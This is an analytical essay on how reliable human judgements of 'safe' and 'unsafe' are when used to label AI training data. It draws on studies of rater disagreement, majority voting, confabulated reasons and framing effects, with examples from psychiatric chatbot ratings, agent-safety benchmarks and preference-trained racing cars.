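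The lowest figure, 0.087, was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clear the reply is about what an AI can't do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4. This pattern is too consistent to come from carelessness or from changes of mind between replies. In interviews afterwards, C said a reply earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

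Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no calibration can resolve. They argue that further discussion might only make the experts conform to one another, and that adjudication assumes a right answer that may not exist. This is only partly convincing. A rubric line such as "score 4 or 5 only if the reply states that it comes from an AI" would probably bring A's and C's scores close together, because anyone can check whether a reply contains that statement. A and C might still disagree about whether to require it, but their disagreement would be about one visible sentence in the instructions instead of being hidden in 360 pairs of scores.

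Low ICCs need the same caution as low kappas, because they too can result from raters giving nearly everything the same score. Expert C's averages on the two harm scales were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room for variation. (The study describes 5 as the best score on every scale, yet interprets those averages as C seeing the most harm. If the description is right, C saw the least harm, and C's strictness about disclaimers didn't extend to harm.)

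To compare topics, the study uses a more direct measure, the average distance of scores from the raters' mean. The experts disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more on those where a mistake could be fatal. The average distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for replies about ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm divided the experts more than any other category, but the paper's table puts replies that might reinforce hallucinations slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only 0.137 points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256).

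### Learning the researchers' standard

Perhaps people need better training before they judge. The best evidence on this comes from driving. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 151 rare and difficult road scenes. Labellers saw camera images with two paths, one taken by an expert driver and one proposed by a planning program. They said whether the program's path added any danger that the expert's path didn't have, or answered "not sure".

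Five people labelled the scenes, three of them researchers on the project. Excluding the unsure cases, the researchers' labels overlapped on 79% of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.71. These two figures are consistent only if "overlap" means that all three gave the same label. The two outsiders were less consistent. They had trouble working out from a path drawn on a picture how the car would move, and so what might go wrong.

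The researchers didn't agree at first either. Only one of them knew the full list of 32 threats and the reasoning behind the labels, and the other two began with noisier labels, much like the outsiders'. Sun and colleagues then added more examples to the guidance, showing how to compare the two paths, when a possible future risk counts as a threat, and when to abstain. They report that this substantially reduced the gap, but they give no before-and-after figures. The outsiders didn't get the same training because there wasn't time, and Sun and colleagues say the outsiders' lower consistency doesn't show that they can't learn.

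As well as teaching attentiveness, the examples "define the intended safety preference", in the paper's words. Here that means worrying about every plausible future danger, as a defensive driver would. The 0.71 therefore measures how well three colleagues had learned a shared standard, and is little evidence of whether people would hold that standard without being taught it.

The scenes reviewers still disputed involved all three causes. Some reviewers missed a drift towards traffic cones or onto a double yellow line because they hadn't used the magnifier carefully. Others saw a drift but thought it was too small to matter. In two scenes, some thought the road was one-way or saw no oncoming traffic, so moving left seemed harmless. Clearer instructions won't prevent this kind of error, because these reviewers had misjudged the scene rather than the rule.

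### Seeing an event or weighing a harm

The car-clip and psychiatrist results suggest the hypothesis that people agree when "unsafe" means a visible event, such as wheels on grass, and disagree when they have to weigh possible harms against each other.

Studies of AI agents, programs that operate phones and other software on a user's behalf, give some evidence that people agree on what is unsafe. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) had two people judge recordings of agents using a phone. Their judgements of safe or unsafe had a kappa of 0.78, and they placed the first unsafe step within half a step of each other on average. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), repeated human labels matched exactly on 98.6% of flags for tool misuse and 91.5% of scores for how risky the agent's tool calls were, but on only 49.6% of scores for helpfulness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because raw agreement will be high if flags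 are rare. The few disagreements about risk were large, nearly always two or more steps on a four-point scale.

People agree less on broader questions. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent respected the authority and safety limits it had been given throughout a four-turn task. They agreed on 128 of 160 recordings, or 80%, which would be a kappa of 0.60 if each person called half of them unsafe. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students sorted 50 unsafe recordings into categories. They matched the benchmark's final labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm resulted, but 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed.

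All of these compare different tasks, so something other than visibility could explain the differences. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) kept the material the same and changed only the instructions. Three groups of 20 people decided which of 200 social media posts were hateful. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among people who followed their own beliefs, 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in a control group without the full guidelines.

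Hatefulness is no more visible in one group than in another, so the hypothesis needs changing. Agreement seems to depend more on whether someone has already decided what counts as unsafe. Labellers agree about a car in the middle of the grass because their instructions define grass as unsafe, so they only have to look. The two labellers disagreed about a car that came back onto the road "but not fully" because nobody had decided how to label that case, even though the wheels were just as visible. People can also agree well on questions that involve weighing harms, once a guideline settles how those harms compare. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts used a written safety protocol to label phone agents' outputs, and the plausible range for kappa was 0.57 to 0.91 on borderline cases and 0.69 to 0.87 on representative ones. With only 40 borderline cases, the study could easily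 have missed a real difference, but there is no sign that agreement collapsed on them.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people judge 150 requests to a chatbot without such a rule, using their own values. This produced the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues later filtered. People disagreed most about requests of medium to fairly high harm. One such request asked which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often, a question that could come from a student or from someone at risk.

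Researchers often remove disputed cases before they publish. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three people label each of 84 agent actions as safe or not, and they were unanimous on 70. In the wider labelling exercise, it dropped four samples because the scenario was ambiguous and four more because several labels were defensible. Sun and colleagues trained two small models to predict their labels, and both were right 72% of the time. When they left out scenes on which the human labellers disagreed, the models scored 93% and 100%. Removing disputed cases makes a benchmark easier to score, but it can then no longer show how a system handles them.

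### What a majority vote removes

The usual remedy for disagreement is to take a majority vote or an average. This works well when the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but the objection is that it treats every minority judgement as a careless mistake.

Suppose 30% of people consider some kind of reply unsafe and wouldn't change their minds however long they reflected. If everyone votes, the majority label is always "safe", and it doesn't show that anyone objected. If three people chosen at random vote on each reply, the objectors will be in the majority about 22% of the time, so nearly identical replies will get different labels depending on who was chosen, and a real difference of opinion will look just like random error.

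Oesterling and colleagues found traces of this in the DICES conversations. They fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. For most groups, some rules identified replies that the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Millennials, for instance, were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded to a flat-earth claim by talking warmly about nature and changing the subject. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, describes majority voting as a main source of demographic discrimination in such data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that averaging presents a value judgement as a fact, but it examined only one hate-speech dataset and offers this as a hypothesis for other data.

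Expert A's mean score on disclaimers was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. Averaging the two psychiatrists' scores gives about 3, a standard that neither of them holds. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it creates a compromise that nobody has argued for and applies it to people in crisis.

In a two-to-one split, the dissenter may speak for a silenced group or may simply have misread the post, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges that three raters are too few to tell which. Li and colleagues measured their raters' age, education, politics, moral values, empathy and other traits. Together these explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the requests explained 27%. The researchers point out that the share for traits was bound to be small, since most of the variation lies between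 requests. Even so, a person's traits are evidently a poor guide to how they will rate a given request. The remaining variation could come from personal convictions that questionnaires miss, or from individual raters being inconsistent.

Some apparent differences in values may also come from people reading the question differently, because "safe" doesn't specify who is supposed to be safe. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examined how harmful people rate AI-generated images to themselves and to others. Demographic groups differed in the gap between the two ratings, but the data couldn't show whether they had different "others" in mind or different ideas of how sensitive those people are.

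Researchers have proposed alternatives to a plain majority. *The Consensus Trap* describes jury learning, in which engineers choose the make-up of a panel and a model predicts how that panel would judge. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding each under-represented group's rules to the majority's, so that whatever any group flags counts as unsafe. Every added group therefore makes the system stricter. If five groups each objected to a different 4% of harmless requests, the system would refuse 20% of harmless requests. Jafari and colleagues would keep the disagreement and use it as a signal that a case needs more cautious behaviour or a human reviewer.

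A chatbot can refer a disputed case to a person, but a car in the middle of a bend has to pass the kerb at some distance, and engineers can't choose that distance just from a record of how opinions differ. Following the stricter labeller is as much a policy choice as taking the average. Before choosing, engineers could show both labellers the disputed clips again, which would remove most of the labelling mistakes and leave mainly real disagreements.

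## Can the reasons people give be relied on?

When two labellers review a disputed clip again, engineers can see where they differ, but not always why. Engineers can ask for a reason to find out whether a labeller rejected the clip because of contact with the grass or because of slowness, but this only works if the labeller gives the true reason.

A labeller's reason may describe the clip or explain the choice. Anyone can check "The car is on the grass" by replaying the clip. "I chose the other one because it was safer" is a report of what caused the choice, which nobody else can observe directly. Engineers can check whether the labeller's other choices fit the report, but they have to take any single report on trust.

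Suppose a labeller picks the clip on the left out of habit, then looks for a reason and notices that the car in the right-hand clip has two wheels on the grass. If the labeller says "I chose the left one because the right one was unsafe", that is a false account of the choice. But the car in the right-hand clip was unsafe, so the label is correct and the claim about the clip is useful. A system that only needs claims about the clips therefore doesn't have to assume that people give their true reasons.

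### From a safety question to a training label

In the car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, a program infers why a person chose a clip from their answers about whether each clip is safe. People are never asked for their reasons. If the person judged only one clip safe, the program gives safety as the reason. If they judged both safe, it attributes the choice to something else, such as speed.

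The reason then changes the training label $\mu$. With plain preferences, a choice of the first clip gives a label of 1, whatever lay behind it. With safety answers, the labels are as follows:

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preference | Label $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (not asked) | 1 |
| No | Yes | (not asked) | 0 |
| No | No | (not asked) | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
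| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |

The researchers chose the values 1 and 0.75, which they call justification weights. A reward difference of about 1.1 between two clips best fits a label of 0.75, just as it would for a person who prefers one clip 75% of the time. Training on that label pushes any larger difference back down towards 1.1, whereas training on a label of 1 always pushes the difference up. The penalty for an unsafe clip can therefore keep growing after the advantage of a fast one has levelled off.

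The strength of the pull is the distance between the predicted probability and the label. When the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being better, a safety label pulls with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary preference with 0.25. At 75%, the ordinary preference no longer pulls, while the safety label still pulls with a strength of 0.25.

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained on safety justifications put safe behaviour ahead of performance. Their proof only shows that safety answers influence training more than ordinary answers while the model's predictions are uncertain. Two ordinary answers then have as much influence as one safety answer, so if very few clips were unsafe, the car could still learn mostly about speed. There was little risk of this in their study, where about three quarters of the answered pairs contained an unsafe clip.

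This design makes the labeller's motives irrelevant. Someone who thinks that clipping the kerb at speed is better driving than crawling along the middle of the road has no way to say so, because the program fills in the preference. What matters is whether the person describes each clip correctly. (Calling just one clip unsafe also saves the labeller the question about preference, which might tempt someone in a hurry.)

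### Less time on the grass, at some cost

To test whether the reasons helped, the researchers trained cars with 500 queries per method, using forced choices between clips, choices that allowed ties, or choices with the safety questions added. The car trained with safety questions spent less time on the grass and kerb than those trained on forced choices (p = 0.0036) or choices with ties (p = 0.0215). It slowed down for bends, while the others often did not and briefly ran onto the grass or spun.

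It also covered less track. Its return, the game's own score, was lower than that of the car trained on choices with ties (p = 0.0058), but not significantly lower than that of the car trained on forced choices (p = 0.16). The researchers conclude that asking for plain preferences may suit a real car race, while asking about safety may suit driving in a city centre.

The p-values come from ten test drives by the best model that each method produced. They make it unlikely that one car just had easier tracks, but they don't measure how much the results would vary with another labeller or another round of training. The car trained on the second labeller's answers stayed off the grass completely, which is somewhat reassuring on this point.

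The experiments with other weights suggest that the reasons themselves helped, though the extra questions may also have made the labeller more careful. If both weights are 1, the reason has no effect on the label and the method becomes ordinary preference learning with ties. For any given weight on ordinary preferences, the car spent less time on the grass as the researchers raised the safety weight. But when they lowered the ordinary weight to 0.6, the car seemed to drive worse in general and touched the grass slightly more.

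The reward model receives a label showing that safety decided a pair, but no explanation in words, so it has to infer from the pictures what made the clip unsafe. Although the labeller's reason was correct, the model probably learned a cruder rule that relied heavily on colour. The car still drove well when the researchers recoloured either the grass or the road, but much worse when they recoloured both. They think the model had learned to associate grey with road and green with danger.

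### Ranking several dangers

In the harder version of the game, the labeller names the worst thing that happened in either clip, and each danger has its own weight. If $w$ is the weight of the danger named, the label is $w$ when the labeller prefers the first clip, $1-w$ when they prefer the second, and 0.5 for a tie. If a car hits another car while driving on the grass, for example, the label uses only the weight for a crash.

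Labellers can make mistakes more easily in this version. The program no longer derives the preference from the safety answers, so a labeller who names a crash and then clicks the wrong clip produces a strong label in favour of crashing. The form also pre-selects "default", meaning no danger, to save a click. A labeller who forgets to name a danger therefore leaves the same record as one who saw none.

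Small changes in the weights visibly changed how the car drove. In tests with potholes but no other cars, a weight of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When the researchers swapped the two weights, the car avoided potholes even if it had to drive on the grass. A difference of 0.05 can have this effect because the model can match a label of 0.95 with a reward difference of about 2.9, whereas a label of 1 always pushes the reward difference higher.

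The weights don't control each danger separately, because one accident can cause another. When the researchers lowered the weight for crashes from 1 to 0.98, the car hit other cars more often, as they expected. It also hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. Lowering the weight for potholes had the opposite side effect, since the car slowed down in potholes and other cars ran into it. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect and advise setting the weights with care when dangers are linked. (They ran significance tests only for the simpler game, so these smaller differences are less certain.)

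With other cars on the road, reducing the weight of ordinary preferences to 0.75 no longer made the car safer in every respect. It hit fewer cars than when every weight was 1, but it spent more time on the grass and hit more potholes. The researchers' explanation is that the preferences recorded as ordinary also contained information about safety. The labeller tended to reject clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but had not yet touched it. "Default" was the correct entry on the form because nothing had gone wrong in the clip, but danger had still influenced the labeller's decision, so the program wrongly treated the choice as unrelated to safety.

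### Defending a choice one never made

In the car study, the form had no place for the real reason. People may also not know their real reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) draws on two psychology experiments. In the older one (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. By Wu's account, nobody mentioned position. Instead, people described differences they thought they saw, so they were wrong about both the stockings and why they had chosen them.

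In the other experiment, from 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness" and the sincere invention of reasons "confabulation". In a later study with moral questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

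Wu tried the same trick on the kind of judgement used to train chatbots. Fifty people, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them a single answer, told them it was the one they had picked, and asked them to explain why. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. People pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

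One person chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which described the morning star as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The person praised it for including that fact. The rejected answer did include it, but that can't have been why the person chose the answer about Lucifer.

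The reasons people gave on the 200 swapped pages fall into four groups:

| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% therefore measures how often people failed to object. In 21% of cases, people clearly confabulated, giving a reason that came from the swapped text. But among the 111 unreported swaps with a reason specific enough to trace, 62% of the reasons fitted the original choice.

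Wu takes those 69 reasons as a sign that people had detected the swap without being able to say so. A simpler explanation is that, having read both answers shortly before, they may have barely looked at the new page and written down what they remembered. If so, their reasons could have been accurate even though they were careless about the page.

Some participants also seem to have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. About 40% showed some awareness of them, including nine who had not objected to any swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire may have prompted some of them to work it out. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a company collecting labels, because the wrong label is recorded either way. But it affects what we can conclude about reasons, since a person who notices a mistake and plays along isn't confused about their own motives.

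The experiment has other limits. It had only 50 participants, and 11 of them made all 18 objections, so the results depend a lot on who took part. The explanation page showed one answer with no "A" or "B" beside it, which made the swap hard to spot, whereas professional labelling software often keeps both answers in view. Participants also had to write a reason of a minimum length, even if they had none to give. Language models sorted the reasons into the four groups, though someone checked the sorting.

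Many of the choices may also have mattered little to participants. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to remember which it was, and can easily find something good to say about the other.

The experiment shows that people can explain a choice they didn't make. It doesn't show that they usually explain their real choices wrongly, and in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the choices. But explanations of unnoticed swaps were no different in length or timing from explanations of real choices, so a company can't filter out invented reasons by looking for short or hasty ones.

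The experiment used written answers, and clips of driving might give different results. Most labellers who chose a clip of a car on the road would probably object if they were asked why they had preferred a clip of it in the middle of the grass. If both clips showed a car driving safely at slightly different speeds, they might well defend either one. Swapping clips in both kinds of pair would be an easy way to test whether people's reasons are more dependable when danger is visible.

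### What people say and what their choices suggest

If someone says that life expectancy mattered most in choosing who should get a kidney, life expectancy ought to predict their choices. In their long-running kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked the people who finished all five sessions (132 by their count) to rate how strongly each of the eight features had influenced them. They also asked for a ranking and an optional description in words. They then compared these reports with each feature's importance in a statistical model fitted to the person's choices.

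The gap between people's importance ratings and the model of their choices was largest for those whose answers were most stable. They relied on few features but rated more as important. The evidence for a difference between the groups is borderline (p = 0.05), and there was no significant difference on the rankings (p = 0.65) or the written descriptions (p = 0.25). These tests only compare groups of people with each other. They don't measure how accurate the reports were overall, so they can't give an error rate for stated reasons.

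Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. Suppose a person rates the influence of four features as 3, 2, 2 and 1 out of 3, which the analysis converts into shares of 37.5%, 25%, 25% and 12.5%. If the features' actual shares of influence on the person's choices are 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, the ratings look almost perfect. If the actual shares are 85% for the top feature and 5% for each of the others, the ratings look badly wrong. But the person still identified the most important feature correctly, and couldn't have used the scale to show that it mattered 17 times as much as any other.

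The scale therefore makes people look less self-aware if they rely on one or two features, as the most consistent people tended to do. The groups differed less on rankings, which don't have this problem.

The fitted model doesn't fully capture people's real reasons either. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about the same kind of choice. Ten of them used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum of features can't represent. One cared whether a patient had children but not whether there were one or two, because they said losing a parent is terrible in either case. Another gave time on the waiting list more weight in the last comparison than in the previous one, because the last patients were otherwise more alike.

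A labeller who compares speed only when both cars are well clear of the kerb follows a rule of this sort. A weighted-sum model would give speed some importance in every pair, including those where the labeller ignores it. The labeller could describe the rule accurately and still appear mistaken, because the model was too simple to capture it.

People in the interviews found it easier to explain a particular choice than to describe their method in general. When the researchers showed them five possible strategies, many said they had been weighing the features. Asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The researchers learned more from the reasons people gave for each comparison than from these general accounts. This suggests asking driving labellers what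 happened in the clip instead of what they generally look for in a safe driver.

### Changing one's mind while explaining

Even reasons about particular cases were not always settled. Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their view of whether a feature mattered while talking about it. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two reconsidered whether a patient's dependents should count. Another had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six people said they were unsure of their judgements, and some of them thought more information might change their minds.

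Keswani and colleagues interpret the changes in the interviews as learning, in which people constructed their preferences as they considered the cases. A survey that collects one click per comparison misses this learning and may record an answer that the person would have withdrawn after another minute of thought.

A change of mind during an explanation doesn't show that the person has thought more clearly. In a later choice blindness experiment with faces, which Wu cites, the false choices influenced what people chose afterwards. Someone who is given a wrong record of their own choice, and perhaps defends it, can come to hold the view in that record. People may also take an interviewer's "why?" as a hint that their answer was wrong.

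The change of mind about working hours looks more like reflection than confabulation. The person had noticed that a patient's ability to work might be evidence about their life after the operation. Other people can judge whether that connection is sound, which makes the reason useful even if the person had really chosen the patient for a different one. But this one case doesn't show that the other three people also improved their judgement, and each interview was too short to show whether the new view lasted. The researchers acknowledge that they could not compare the reasons people gave with considerations they left unspoken.

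An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Labellers would judge a set of clips, then explain half of their answers and change any of those they wanted to. A week later, they would judge every clip again. If explaining helps people work out what they think, their answers to the explained clips should be more stable than the rest. If it only produces an argument for the moment, those answers should be no more stable, and many of the revised ones should change back. Answers can also be stable because people remember a bad argument and stick to it, so some clips would need a known right answer, such as whether a wheel crossed the line.

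Until someone runs such an experiment, engineers can at least choose when to ask the safety questions. In the simpler car game they come before the preference, so the labeller isn't defending a choice already recorded, though they may already have a favourite in mind. Letting people revise their safety answers after a short explanation would catch some of the second thoughts that appeared in the interviews. Engineers could then keep both answers and replay the clips where they differ.

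## How wording and display change the answer

Besides deciding when to ask about safety, engineers choose the question's wording, the available answers, and what appears on the screen. The fourth premise of the argument for relying on people is that none of these choices alters their judgement. A framing effect occurs when people answer differently because the same facts are worded or displayed differently.

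### How to detect a framing effect

The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader must choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of a second group who read about deaths.

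If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently had they read the other version. The Many Labs project, which repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people and published the results in 2014, found a shift in the same direction, at about half the original size. (The wording may explain some of it, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't strictly say what happens to the other 400.)

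In a comparison like this, random slips affect both groups alike, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a new display moves 20% of people from A to B and another 20% from B to A, the totals stay the same. Researchers can find those changes by asking the same person both ways, but then they have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers when the display stays the same and 70% when it changes, only the ten-point difference is a framing effect.

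Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether wording affected the harm scores in PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that the same people had rated and that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

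The first request sounds like sabotage, while the second could come from someone who recklessly wants more electricity. That might justify a small gap, but hardly a score of 0 for disabling a reactor's shutdown system. A bigger problem is that some of the 16.7% must be ordinary inconsistency, and we can't tell how much because nobody rated an identical PluriHarms request twice. In PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings, people's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. Scores for the reworded PluriHarms requests differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. This comparison is rough because people answered different questions in the two collections, but it suggests that wording caused only part of the inconsistency.

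### "Better" or "safer"

Suppose one clip shows a fast car 40 cm from the kerb and the other shows a slow car a metre away. Most labellers would presumably pick the slow car if asked which is safer. If asked which is better, they have to weigh speed against distance from the kerb, and may disagree. The first question gives clearer information about danger, but engineers can also learn something about the trade-off from the second.

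The closest test of such a change in wording is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), although it didn't use the word "safer". It examines a mismatch between how people judge clips and how researchers interpret their answers when training a reward model. Researchers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip, as in the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, but people may instead judge whether the decisions in the clip were good.

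The two can come apart in their test game, where a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Say the vehicle starts ten moves from the destination:

- In clip 1, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. It is now 13 moves away and can still earn 37 points, so the best possible final score is 36.
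- In clip 2, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. It is seven moves away and can still earn 43 points, so the best possible final score is 40.

Someone who adds up the points prefers clip 1. But in clip 1 the vehicle scored four points fewer than it could have with the best decisions, while in clip 2 it scored as many as it could. This shortfall is called regret, and someone who judges by regret prefers clip 2.

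The difference matters for safety whenever a clip ends before the accident. If we count only contact with the grass, a clip of a car accelerating towards a sharp bend shows no mistake, even though accelerating there is already a bad decision. The labeller in the harder car-racing game seems to have judged the decision when rejecting clips of a car heading for an obstacle.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants how the game awarded points, then varied only the question they asked each group. They compared each group's answers with those of people asked "Which path do you prefer?" In a second game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly.

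| Game | Question | Intended to favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance involved | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Adding up the points | Small shift as intended (p < 0.05) |
| No chance involved | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Random tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points so far plus prospects at the end | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards regret (p < 0.05) |

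With only nine or ten people per question, the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects. People's answers to the neutral question also fitted regret fairly well already, which left little room to move closer to it. The only significant effect, in the last row, was one the researchers hadn't intended, so it is risky to word a question by intuition.

How the instructions define "better" may matter more than a word in the question. One version of the car-racing study never asked whether a clip was safe, but its protocol still had the labeller prefer a car that stayed on the road to one that touched the grass. So "better" meant "safer" whenever only one car left the road. Kazantzidis and colleagues got a safer car mainly by giving those answers more weight in training, so their result is poor evidence that asking about safety changes what people choose.

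### Rating one reply or comparing two

Many engineers prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect comparisons to be easier for people and to produce more reliable answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 people from a graduate computer science course, using dialogues released by Anthropic. Each person rated single chatbot replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same replies in pairs, choosing the better one or neither. There were 720 pairs in all.

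To make the two formats comparable, the researchers counted the higher-rated reply in each pair as the preferred one. Comparing replies was only slightly more reliable than rating them. Two people agreed on 59% of pairs when they compared the replies (kappa 0.40) and 54% when they rated them (kappa 0.38).

The same person also gave different answers in the two formats. Their preferences matched on only 60% of pairs. On 28%, they had a preference in one format but not the other, and on 12% their preference reversed. Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two tasks may measure different things. That would fit older psychology experiments, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, where people chose one option but gave the rejected one a higher rating.

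The 60% doesn't prove that the format changed people's answers, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their preferences when the format stayed the same. If Dsouza and Kovatchev's participants were about as inconsistent, the change of format would explain only a few of the mismatches. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so answers in the two formats might agree more if the question were clearer.

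Another reason not to rely on comparisons alone for safety is that someone can choose between two cars in the middle of the grass without recording that both were unsafe. A rating can record that, as can yes-or-no questions about each clip, like those in the car-racing study.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also had a person label single pictures as grass or kerb, new road, or road the car had already covered. The car trained on these labels covered less track than the one trained with safety questions (p = 0.0002) and spent more time on the grass (p = 0.0149). This may be partly because the learned simulator didn't show the sections of track clearly, so the labeller had to guess from the accelerator reading and the approaching bend whether the car had reached new road. Training on plain comparisons also improved the driving but had no obvious effect on safety.

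### "Equal", "skip" and position

A form that makes people choose records a preference even when they don't have one. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparisons, people chose neither reply 20% of the time. If a labeller has no preference on that share of pairs but has to choose, and so picks at random, two rounds of answers will match only 90% of the time, even if the labeller is perfectly consistent on the rest.

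Engineers can avoid this with an "equal" button, a "skip" button or both, but they affect training differently. If the reward model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being better, answering "equal" pulls that prediction towards 50%, while skipping the pair leaves it unchanged. Labellers therefore need to know which button to press when a choice is hard.

The rules in the car-racing study show how much can depend on this. If one car stays on the grass while the other drives onto it, the labeller calls them equal. If one car stays on the grass while the other comes back to the road, the labeller skips the pair. The labels therefore never directly record that getting back to the road is better than staying on the grass, though the reward model may still learn this from other clips.

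Adding the "equal" button made no significant difference to the distance the car covered (p = 0.18) or its time on the grass (p = 0.49). But in the version without the button, the labeller skipped the pairs that would have counted as equal. The experiment therefore compares recording ties with discarding them, and does not test the effect of forcing people to choose.

Position can matter most when people have little else to go on. Shoppers choosing among the identical stockings, for example, favoured the rightmost pair. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparisons, people preferred the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%. They attribute this gap to quality, because the first replies also got the top mark more often when people rated each reply on its own (23% against 16%). That check is sensible, but showing each pair in both orders would have been better.

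Showing each pair of clips in both orders removes most of a position bias. Suppose a person picks the left-hand clip 60% of the time when two clips are equally good. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this bias adds about 0.4 to the reward of the left-hand clip. A clip that would win 73% of the time without the bias will then win about 80% of the time on the left and 64% on the right, which averages to 72%. But if the software always puts a newer version of the agent on the left, the reward model will learn the bias as a preference for the new version.

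The order of the questions also matters, because people are still working out their criteria when they start. In interviews for *FARPLS*, the study of robot arms moving cans, one person at first thought it essential that the robot didn't knock a can over, but gave collisions a different priority after seeing it pick up a fallen can. Others couldn't tell whether a path was long until they had seen more paths. If every labeller starts with the same pairs, those pairs get all the uncertain early answers. Shuffling the pairs for each labeller spreads these answers out, and starting with a few practice pairs would let engineers discard the least reliable ones.

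### A headset or a screen

People who judge robots usually watch a video, which may not convey how close a robot would feel in the same room. The robot-path study by de Heuvel and colleagues used three displays: a virtual-reality headset, a video from above, and a video from the position of a person standing in the room.

About a third of people's answers changed between any two displays, and answers to the two videos matched each other no more often than they matched answers given in the headset. If the headset itself had a large effect, answers to the two videos should have matched more often. Either the viewpoint matters as much as the headset, or much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. People also couldn't replay a path, which probably made their answers less consistent.

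When someone's answers differed, the path they chose on video tended to be shorter and straighter than their choice in virtual reality, and it sometimes passed closer to the person in the room. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two paths in each pair differed. Still, a shift towards closer paths is more worrying than random switching, because asking more people the same way won't remove it.

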